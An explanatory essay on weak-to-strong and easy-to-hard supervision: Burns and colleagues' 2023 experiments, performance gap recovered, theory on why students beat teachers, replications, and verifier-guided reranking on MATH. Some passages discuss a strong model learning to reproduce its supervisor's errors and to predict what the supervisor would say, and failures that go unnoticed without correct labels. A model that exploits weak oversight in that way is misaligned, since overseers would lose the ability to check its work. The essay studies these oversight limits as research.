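# Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard supervision as ways to raise AI capability

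## What is weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard supervision, and when does it count as a capability technique?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training an AI model on labels from a less able model. Easy-to-hard supervision means training a model only on problems that someone can label reliably, then using it on harder ones. AI safety researchers took up both methods in 2023 and 2024 to study, on a small scale, a problem they expected to face later, when people would have to supervise AI systems more able than themselves. The same methods can also raise a model's score on a task where good labels are scarce or expensive.

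The supervision problem comes from the way developers build assistants. They first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model that writes fluently but follows instructions poorly. All later training is called post-training, and much of it relies on a person who can tell whether an answer is good. OpenAI's research announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of new code. Even experts would struggle to understand the code, so they could not tell whether it did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

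Post-training takes several forms. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given responses. Preference tuning trains it to favour a chosen response over a rejected one, most commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a checker that accepts or rejects the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. A verifier is any model or program that scores whether a solution is correct. A pseudo-label is a model's own guess that developers use in training as if it were correct.

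### The 2023 experiment

Nobody in 2023 could test human supervision of a broadly superhuman model, because no such model existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had formed that July to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people.

For each task they split the training data in half. They finetuned a small model, the weak teacher, on one half with correct labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, mistakes included, and a much larger model, the strong student, trained on those labels without seeing the correct ones. For comparison they also finetuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling: roughly, the best it could do on the task. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest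 had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. (The family does not include GPT-2 itself. A "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small relative of GPT-4.)

The distance between teacher and ceiling supplies the scale for the result, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student score − teacher score) / (ceiling score − teacher score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. Any result above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalization. Since PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how many points the student gained. With the same ceiling, a PGR of 0.5 would mean a gain of only one point if the teacher had scored 88%.

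Burns and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%, made from 22 language datasets on subjects from commonsense reasoning to ethics. The second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of two responses a human labeller had preferred, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward models.

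Students almost always outperformed their teachers. The paper's introduction says that when GPT-4 was finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model for language tasks, it typically recovered about half the performance gap. For the smallest teacher and largest student, however, a later passage gives a median of about 25%, and an appendix gives an average of about 20%. "Half" is therefore probably too high for the widest gaps between teacher and student.

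Plain finetuning has an obvious weakness, which is that it rewards the student for copying the teacher's errors. To counter this the team added what they named an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and this one has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, teacher's label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own prediction rounded to yes or no)

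CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the weight given to the student's own prediction. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 while the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the two parts together act like a single target of 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Training then pushes the student's probability of "yes" up towards 0.85, although the teacher rated "no" more likely. In the experiments, α rose from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The authors adjusted the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This requires knowing how common each answer is, and they thought it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

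With this change, the median PGR for the smallest teacher and largest student rose to nearly 80%, though smaller students did slightly worse than with plain finetuning. Even with this improvement, the GPT-4 student performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks, by OpenAI's estimate. Burns and colleagues note that the method is closely related to entropy minimization, a technique from 2004 for learning when only some of the data has labels.

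In chess, by contrast, the smallest teachers produced a PGR close to zero, while a teacher only a little smaller than its student could produce one above 40%. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, in which a small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh puzzles for a larger one still. Using two intermediate sizes between the first teacher and the final student improved the PGR, most of all for the largest students. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks in early trials, and none on reward modelling.

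Results were consistently poor on reward modelling. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. Finetuning first on the text of the responses, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Of the three tasks, this is the nearest to how developers actually shape an assistant's behaviour, so its poor results deserve more than a third of the weight. Burns and colleagues concluded in 2023 that naive RLHF would likely scale poorly to superhuman models, but softened this to "may scale poorly" in the 2024 conference version.

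PGR also leaves out the student's score before it was trained on the teacher's labels, which is the first thing to check if the goal is simply a better model. At Burns's talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, given in the week of the paper's release, a listener asked whether ignoring the weak labels might work better. Burns answered that prompting the model with no examples was competitive for the very largest models, including GPT-4, but clearly worse for smaller ones. On chess, some students of much weaker teachers scored below the same model without any finetuning, which PGR alone would not reveal.

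The authors name two differences between their set-up and the future problem that could make their results too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including the errors, so a superhuman student might simply reproduce what its supervisor would say. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating small models. When the team made copying trivial by including the supervisor's answer in every prompt, the average PGR fell to 0.002, or 0.046 with the confidence loss.

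The second disanalogy is leakage from pretraining. GPT-4 had learned from human text that contains, at least indirectly, answers to many of the test questions, whereas a model may have superhuman knowledge that never appeared in its data, and this may be harder to draw out. An experiment with images partly tests this concern. The students had learned from unlabeled images, and their teacher, AlexNet, an old image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So some generalization occurs without the leakage, at least for a familiar task such as naming objects.

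OpenAI released code with the paper and announced $10 million in grants for alignment research, and others used the 2023 figures as a baseline. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem again in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using two small open models and a set of human preferences between chat responses. Two of the authors spent a week tuning four earlier methods and got a best PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own ideas for five days and reached 0.97. The best idea also carried over to mathematics and coding tests. But when the authors tried one of the agents' strong ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to get a usable signal from the larger model, and they note that the agents' ideas tend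 to exploit features of the particular data and models. So a PGR near 1 on small models is, for now, poor evidence of a gain on large ones.

### Easy-to-hard supervision

In the experiments above, the student got a label for every training problem, but some of the labels were wrong. Easy-to-hard supervision assumes that the labels are correct but only cover problems up to a certain difficulty. For example, a person can reliably mark school algebra but can't mark research mathematics at all. Researchers hope that a model that has learned to do school algebra properly will do research mathematics to the same standard.

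*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models trained on easy data often did nearly as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data. They recovered 70 to 100% of the gap between a model with no supervision and one supervised on the hard problems themselves. Unlike PGR, this scale sets zero at the model's unaided performance, so it measures improvement over the untouched model. The study also found that easy data can be the better choice when hard data is noisier or more expensive to collect. However, the benefit may shrink when the test problems are much harder than the training ones, and the study could not rule out that the models had memorised some hard answers during pretraining.

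Burns and colleagues had found the first of these limits in chess. They finetuned models only on puzzles below a given difficulty rating, with cut-offs from 800 to 1300. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than a model without finetuning, or slightly worse. Finetuning is the simplest way to use easy labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) instead trains a verifier on easy problems and uses it to guide work on hard ones.

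Later work has been more cautious. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested easy-to-hard methods, along with methods that use no labels, on datasets with difficulties that real tasks are likely to share. In some datasets, a feature unrelated to truth was more prominent than truth. This hurt every prompting and probing method in the study, and combining methods only partly fixed the problem. The paper adds that in real use, without correct labels, such failures could go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related problem. If good performance on easy tasks reliably transferred to hard ones, developers would not need to evaluate the hard tasks, but they can't confirm that it transfers without some way to evaluate them.

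### When the methods count as capability techniques

A developer who only wants a higher score mostly doesn't have that problem. Someone improving a model at mathematics has a test with known answers, so they can try weak labels or easy problems and keep whatever works. A safety researcher may do identical training runs, but hides the correct labels on purpose to learn what happens when nobody can grade the student.

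So a method is reused for capability when both its aim and its measure of success are a better score on a task, regardless of the training procedure or who supervises. Burns and colleagues measured success by task accuracy, since PGR is calculated from accuracies, but their work doesn't meet this test because they aimed to learn whether weak supervision could control a stronger system. A laboratory that applies their confidence loss to raise a coding benchmark score with cheap labels has reused it for capability, even if it cites them and calls the work alignment.

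The authors anticipated some of this. They listed near-term usefulness among the advantages of their set-up, and suggested as a milestone getting GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision, which they said would make alignment "much simpler and cheaper today". They also warned that alignment research often goes wrong by putting present usefulness ahead of the future problem. The test doesn't clearly classify their milestone, because safety researchers want models to follow instructions and customers pay for models that do.

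Elicitation makes it even harder to say whether weak supervision counts as a capability technique. To elicit an ability is to get a model to use one it already has, rather than to teach it a new one. Burns and colleagues hope weak supervision can work because "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows". If so, weak supervision arguably uncovers capability without adding any. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further. It claims that base models already have strong capabilities for the tasks people give them and that post-training adds little, and it proposes leaving out the weak supervisor entirely.

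How would one tell elicitation from teaching? Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether the model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic budget of attempts. If it could, training that makes the behaviour more frequent is elicitation. If training brings within reach something that was practically out of reach before, that is creation, their word for teaching. The name of the algorithm settles nothing, they argue, because SFT on richer data can create and reinforcement learning can merely elicit. When reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point, its ideal result is a simple reweighting:

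new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose β is 0.1, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and before training the model gives the wrong answer a thousand times as often as the correct one. Training then multiplies the correct answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it about 22 times as common as the wrong one. The model now nearly always succeeds on a benchmark that allows a single attempt, where it used to fail almost every time, but by Li and Liu's criterion it may have gained no new capability.

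Scores also cannot show whether training elicited an ability or taught it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same before training, and that both elicitation and teaching can raise accuracy as data accumulates. They propose measuring how much a model learns from its training data. For each training label, they take the model's loss when it first sees the example and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, then add up the differences. The sum is small if the loss drops to its final level after a handful of examples, as one would expect if the model already had the ability, and large if the loss declines slowly over many examples. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and toy models, so it mainly offers a way to frame the question for a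 real training run, rather than an answer for any particular run.

A gain from elicitation counts as capability reuse like any other gain, because training that brings out an ability the model never showed in its answers changes what the model can do in practice. However, elicitation alone cannot take a student past what it could already reach. It also poses a more worrying risk than teaching new abilities. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent capability may need very little data or compute to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with few resources.

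## Why can a model outperform the labels it was trained on?

The simplest reason is that errors can average out. Suppose a teacher labels 70% of examples correctly and scatters its mistakes at random, like misprints. Now take five examples so alike that they share the same correct answer and the student cannot tell them apart. The student has to give all five the same label, and it fits the teacher best by choosing whichever label most of them carry. The chance that at least three of the five labels are correct is

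10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The student gets about 84% right after training on labels that are 70% right. With 25 examples in the group instead of five, it would get about 98%.

This gain disappears if the teacher errs systematically. When a teacher is always right on 70% of the kinds of example it meets and always wrong on the other 30%, all five labels in a group agree, so taking the majority changes nothing and the student also ends up at 70% accuracy. Averaging can even lower accuracy. On a kind of example where the teacher is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five labels is right about 32% of the time.

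Burns and colleagues tested in an appendix how much the pattern of label errors matters. They made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model but put the errors on different examples: random ones, the longest ones, or the ones that the ceiling model got right most confidently. The results varied widely. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with a real weak model's errors they often improved at first and then started to learn the mistakes.

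Real teachers are closer to the systematic case. A weak model that misreads a question will usually misread it the same way every time, so asking it again doesn't help. Its errors can only average out across different examples that the student treats as alike, so whether the student can improve on its teacher depends on how it groups examples.

### Correcting errors and filling gaps

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) distinguish pseudo-label correction, where the student is more accurate than the teacher on examples the teacher labelled, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on examples the teacher left unlabelled.

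Lang and colleagues use a crude teacher for film reviews as their running example. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match this teacher perfectly by using just those two words, but it then repeats all of the teacher's mistakes and has no basis for labelling reviews that contain neither word. A student can instead be built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The teacher labels a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time" positive, but SentenceBERT gives it numbers close to those of other negative reviews, so the student can't easily copy the mistake without getting those reviews wrong too. Lang and colleagues conclude that the student improves when it is "unable to fit the mistakes of the weak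 teacher without incurring additional error".

The theory requires the student to be robust, meaning that it gives the same label to an example and its neighbours (for text, these might be paraphrases). It also requires the data to have a property called expansion, meaning that correctly labelled examples have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. If a group makes up a share s of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include a share greater than c × s of the mislabelled ones, where c measures how strong the expansion is. This only has to hold for fairly large groups of a kind that the student could produce.

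For a fully robust student that fits the labels reasonably well, the bound on each class of example is

student error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. Take a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time, an expansion of 0.8, and a student that disagrees with 15% of the labels. The student's error is then at most 0.15 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.11, a little over half the teacher's. With no expansion at all, the same formula gives 0.35, because every disagreement might be a new mistake on top of the old ones. A student that is less than fully robust incurs an extra penalty. Earlier theories of this kind needed near-perfect robustness, but Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that merely give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours.

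Coverage expansion requires unlabelled examples to have neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones, in roughly the right proportions. The ideal case is easy to work out by hand. With two possible answers, a student with error rate e disagrees with the teacher whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α of the time, which gives

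e = (disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α)

If a teacher has a 20% error rate and a student disagrees with 26% of its labels, the student is therefore wrong only 10% of the time. The student has the same error rate on the unlabelled examples if they are connected to the labelled ones in this way.

Lang and colleagues tested the two-word rule on IMDb film reviews, using a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT as the student. On negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% across five training runs. The student didn't improve on the rule for positive reviews, where the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The measured expansion was much lower for positive reviews (0.50 against 0.85), so the theory correctly distinguished the two cases. On reviews where the rule gave no label, the student was wrong at most 16% of the time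 for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, which is much better than guessing. But the test used only one dataset and one very simple teacher. Finding the group with the worst expansion is also computationally intractable, so they searched for it with a heuristic, which can overestimate the expansion.

### How disagreement measures the gain

Lang and colleagues explain when a student can correct its teacher, but their conditions are hard to check. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer something simpler to measure. They look at predicting a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's. Under the assumptions below,

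student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. If the student copies the teacher exactly, the misfit is zero, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

The proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and squared error is squared distance. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the teacher. The proof assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the reachable set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two reachable points stays inside the set. In the triangle formed by the teacher, the student and the truth, the angle at the student must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the student could get nearer the teacher by taking a small step towards the truth, but it is already at the nearest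 reachable point. It follows from Pythagoras's theorem that the student's squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between student and teacher.

If the student trains only a linear layer on top of fixed features, the bound becomes an equality. The teacher's error of 0.30 splits into 0.18 that the student's features can express and 0.12 that they can't. The student copies the 0.18 but can't copy the 0.12, which is the only reason it improves on the teacher.

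Each assumption rules out something that matters in practice:

- Squared error leaves out classification, and with it the yes-or-no tasks in the 2023 experiments and the way language models predict words.
- A convex set of reachable predictions fits a linear layer on frozen features, but generally not a network that changes all its weights during finetuning.
- The truth must be reachable, which excludes tasks for which the student lacks the right features.
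- Training must find the exact best fit to the teacher over all possible data. This excludes small datasets, stopping early, and extra terms such as the confidence loss.

Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which loosens the bound. If the student can only get within a small distance ε of the truth, the bound grows by a term proportional to √ε. With n labelled examples instead of unlimited data, it grows by terms that shrink as 1/n^(1/4), so halving them takes sixteen times as many examples. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) relaxes the other two. It extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, and partly removes the convexity requirement by letting the student be a weighted mixture of k models and adding an error term that vanishes as k grows.

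In experiments with artificial data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The gain also tracked the misfit when Charikar and colleagues used small, briefly trained networks to teach MolBERT, a larger model pretrained on molecules, to predict physical properties. This suggests choosing the teacher with the lowest error minus misfit when several are available. The teacher chosen this way produced the best student on two of three molecule datasets. On one of those two, several of the calculated limits on the student's error were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the extra terms were not small. The rule is therefore better for ranking teachers than for predicting the student's error. It also requires some correct labels to measure each teacher's error.

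The same experiments showed that the larger model isn't always the stronger one. With far less pretraining data, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one, so the two swapped roles as weak and strong model.

### How the student loses its advantage

The misfit bound gives a minimum gain for a given amount of disagreement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add a maximum. For classification they show that

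teacher error − C√d ≤ student error ≤ teacher error + C√d

Here d is the disagreement between teacher and student, measured by how far apart their predicted probabilities are, and C is a positive constant. The student must therefore disagree with its teacher a lot to beat it by a wide margin, but ordinary training on the teacher's labels pushes d as low as possible. If training cuts d to a quarter, the largest possible gain halves. The upper half of the formula doesn't guarantee improvement either, since it allows the student to end up worse than the teacher. The theorem gives no usable value for C, so developers can't use it to predict the gain, but it does show why a better teacher helps.

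Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When there are two possible answers, the calibration errors of student and teacher differ by at most √(1 − e⁻ᵈ), or about 10 percentage points at d = 0.01. So a student that closely copies an overconfident teacher will be overconfident too.

They then tested the effect of longer training, using small GPT-2 and Pythia models and pairs of responses labelled for harmlessness. As the students copied their teachers more closely, their accuracy fell. The largest GPT-2 model dropped below the 90.95% accuracy of its teacher, the smallest GPT-2 model. The students' calibration improved at the same time, because the small teachers happened to be well calibrated.

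Too many labels can have the same effect as too much training. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Zeinalpour and Najafi study linear models in which the student has the same capacity as its teacher and is trained in the same way, always to completion. The student still beats the teacher, but only with an intermediate number of labels. It learns too little from fewer labels, while more labels give it enough information to reconstruct the teacher's noise. They report that Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that extra labels beyond some point wiped out the gain in language models, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) find a related pattern over time in simple image networks, where a student with plentiful data corrects labels early in training and may then get worse.

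More data does not remove every kind of error. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels converges to a biased answer, whether or not the labels are refined first. The paper proves that an unbiased procedure exists in its theoretical setting, but does not show how to make one practical for language models.

A November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences and can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what the corrected book would have taught. But a strong enough student could learn to predict the typos too. From a Bayesian point of view, training compares hypotheses by how well they predict the labels, and "copy the teacher" predicts them better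 than "tell the truth".

This could happen quickly. Suppose the student starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the truth over an exact copy of the teacher, and the teacher is wrong 30% of the time. Under the truth hypothesis, those errors are random noise, so each correct label has probability 0.7 and each wrong one 0.3, while under the copy hypothesis every label has probability 1. Each label shifts the odds towards the copy by a factor of about 1.84 on average, so the copy is ahead after roughly 23 labels.

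Real students train on thousands of labels and often still beat their teachers, so something in this picture must be wrong for them. The post argues that a stronger model doesn't automatically contain a copy of a weaker one. For example, a teacher might be evenly split between "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails". If it produces each label separately, the labels will be a mix of heads and tails, which neither hypothesis describes. A student with more hypotheses than the teacher might still lack the one it needs to copy the teacher, "this coin is fair". The post compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a computer much more powerful than the console. Copying is therefore hard when the student is only somewhat stronger, and should become easier as the gap widens.

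I find this argument convincing as a claim about the limit, but it doesn't include an estimate of where the limit lies. The post says the limit could be closer if the student's pretraining data include a lot of text written by its teacher, because the student would already have learned to copy the teacher. This would be a practical concern for any developer whose teacher's output has spread across the web.

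The proposed remedy treats each weak label as soft evidence, for instance by doubling the odds of the labelled answer instead of taking it as certain, and caps the total influence of all the labels. Without the cap, the student would still learn to copy the labels if given enough soft evidence. The author admits rushing the formal details and does not expect the idea to bring superhuman performance any closer.

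### Tests on language models

The research group EleutherAI tested the basic effect on openly available models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B, which is sixteen times larger, as the student. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the 25 datasets, so there was no gap to recover. The student did better than its teacher on all 21 of the others.

Attempts to increase the gain mostly failed. Having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent improvement. A simple classifier trained on the student's internal activations didn't consistently help either, whether it was used to drop the tenth of the data where it disagreed most with the teacher or to replace the teacher's labels with its own predictions. The confidence loss from the 2023 experiments beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference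 was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it in models of this size, but a lot more in much larger ones.

EleutherAI also explains the effect in Bayesian terms. The labels push the student towards the teacher's habits, while the student's pretraining acts as a prior towards the truth. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks.

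Results from a similar set-up make that doubtful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The average scores were:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
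| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Even with the confidence loss, the trained students scored almost four points below students trained on correct labels. They finished 7.4 points above their starting score but only 3.3 above their teachers.

Goel and colleagues wanted to know why some tasks gain more than others, and suspected that it depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance alone, so raw agreement is misleading. Their similarity measure subtracts the chance level:

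similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models in fact agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version uses the models' predicted probabilities instead of their final answers.

The more similar the student and teacher were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the models. After controlling for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity was also not deliberately varied, so these results don't establish that it caused the smaller gains.

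The paper also examines whether the student only brings out its own knowledge or also learns some of the teacher's. It uses the student trained on correct labels to represent what the student could know by itself. On test questions that this model got right and the teacher got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which the paper attributes to elicitation. On questions that the teacher got right and this model got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the teacher.

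I would be careful with the 42.2%, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a second copy of the same model trained on correct labels would also, by luck, correctly answer some questions the first copy got wrong. The higher estimate of the ceiling, 89.2%, has a similar problem. It counts a question as solved if either the teacher or the model trained on correct labels gets it right, but no training method can determine in advance which one to trust. Some transfer from teacher to student seems likely, but these figures don't show how much.

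Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, it will become harder to find a teacher whose errors the student doesn't share, which could make weak supervision less useful over time.

### What to expect when the goal is capability

The theory predicts that weak labels will take a student past its teacher mainly where the student already has the relevant knowledge. The misfit bound assumes this by requiring that the student can reach the truth. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the effect as drawing out latent knowledge, but its model of the student starts with knowledge of the task built in, so it isn't independent evidence that real students have such knowledge. The LessWrong post concludes that the student's performance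 should be limited to roughly the best found in the pretraining data, unless the way the network generalizes happens to take it further.

If the student lacks the knowledge, it can still learn from the teacher, but it should end up at about the teacher's level, which may be well above where it started. For example, a model that has never seen a company's internal rules for sorting customer complaints could learn them from a smaller model that has, but it would also learn most of the smaller model's misunderstandings.

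Random error is the exception, because a student can average it out without knowing anything special about the task. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, for a simple type of model, that if the teacher's error comes mostly from chance variation in its training sample, a student can always achieve an error that shrinks faster than the teacher's as data grow. Reducing a systematic bias takes further conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in favourable cases student error scales as the square of teacher error, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all.

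The 2023 results only partly fit the prediction. Models gained a lot on ordinary language questions, as expected after training on so much text. But that text presumably also covered what people like and dislike, and the models still recovered little of the gap when predicting human preferences. So besides the student having the relevant knowledge, the teacher's errors must be hard for it to copy, and training must stop before it learns them. A capability developer can find that stopping point with a small set of correct labels.

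## Can a verifier trained on easy problems guide work on hard ones?

For many kinds of problem, checking a solution is easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand, for example, takes much longer than multiplying 89 by 97 to check the answer. The method in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* relies on this difference. A model that learns from easy problems what a correct solution looks like may also recognise correct solutions to problems it can rarely solve. Its scores can then be used in place of labels where nobody can supply them.

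A verifier trained on easy problems can guide work on hard ones only if its skill at checking carries over to the hard problems. That skill also has to carry over better than skill at solving does. Otherwise, a developer could train the solver on easy problems and do without a verifier.

### How the method works

The experiments used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The models were given solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, which counted as easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The models were the 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics (7B means seven billion parameters).

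The solver first learns to imitate solutions to the easy problems. The verifier also trains on easy problems. It can be an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a whole solution is correct, or a process reward model, which judges each step and so needs a label for every step. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, one of the two training sets. The labels for the other, MetaMATH, came from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that continues a solution several times from a given step and counts how many of the continuations reach the known answer.

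GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K and ChatGPT wrote those in MetaMATH, as substitutes for human demonstrations. Both models were much better at mathematics than Llemma, so the solver also benefited from a stronger model's work.

The solver then writes many solutions to a hard problem, and the verifier scores each one. In the paper's voting method, a solution's score is the product of its step scores from a process reward model, so steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.405. A developer can use the scores as rewards to train the solver with reinforcement learning, or use them only to choose among its answers, which is called reranking and leaves the solver unchanged.

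Weighted voting was the reranking method that worked best. Suppose the solver writes five solutions to one problem. Three end in answer A, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and two end in answer B, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks A by three to two. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer, which gives A 0.6 and B 1.7, and picks B.

The alternative, best-of-n, takes the answer from the highest-scoring solution, which is also B here. But if a sixth solution ends in a wrong answer C and the verifier mistakenly scores it 0.95, best-of-n switches to C while the weighted vote stays with B. The researchers suspect that this kind of error, which they call over-optimization, is why best-of-n did worse in their experiments.

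### What the verifier added

Training the solver only on easy problems lowered its accuracy surprisingly little. After SFT on easy MetaMATH problems, the 34B model solved 32.2% of MATH500, a standard test set of 500 problems from all five difficulty levels, compared with 35.4% after SFT on every level. With PRM800K instead of MetaMATH, the difference was under one point.

Reranking added much more. With a verifier and 1,024 samples per problem, the 34B model reached 52.5%, while 34B solvers trained on easy problems reached at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 samples. Some of that gap may come from the difference in sample counts, but weighted voting also beat majority voting at equal sample counts, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. Even a 7B verifier improved the 34B solver's results, so a smaller model gave useful supervision to a larger one.

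The best-known figure from the reinforcement learning experiments is 34.0% on MATH500 for the 7B model, a point above the previous best result, which had used training problems from all levels. Splitting the score by difficulty makes it less impressive:

| Training of the 7B model (MetaMATH) | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| SFT on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
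| The same, then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning on all problems with the verifier | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The test has 262 hard problems (levels 4 and 5), so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% means the model solved three more of them. It solved 23 more of the easy ones. Reinforcement learning on easy problems without the verifier had gained one of the three, and adding the verifier and the hard questions gained the other two. With PRM800K, adding them also gained two hard problems. Differences this small could easily be chance.

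Another run used DPO in repeated rounds and also reached 34.0%, without any hard questions. Adding hard questions scored by the verifier lowered accuracy on hard test problems to 10.7%. The researchers chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on validation problems from all five levels, so they did use correct answers to hard problems. A capability developer would do the same, but it weakens the claim that the models needed supervision only on easy problems. The case for the method therefore depends on the reranking results.

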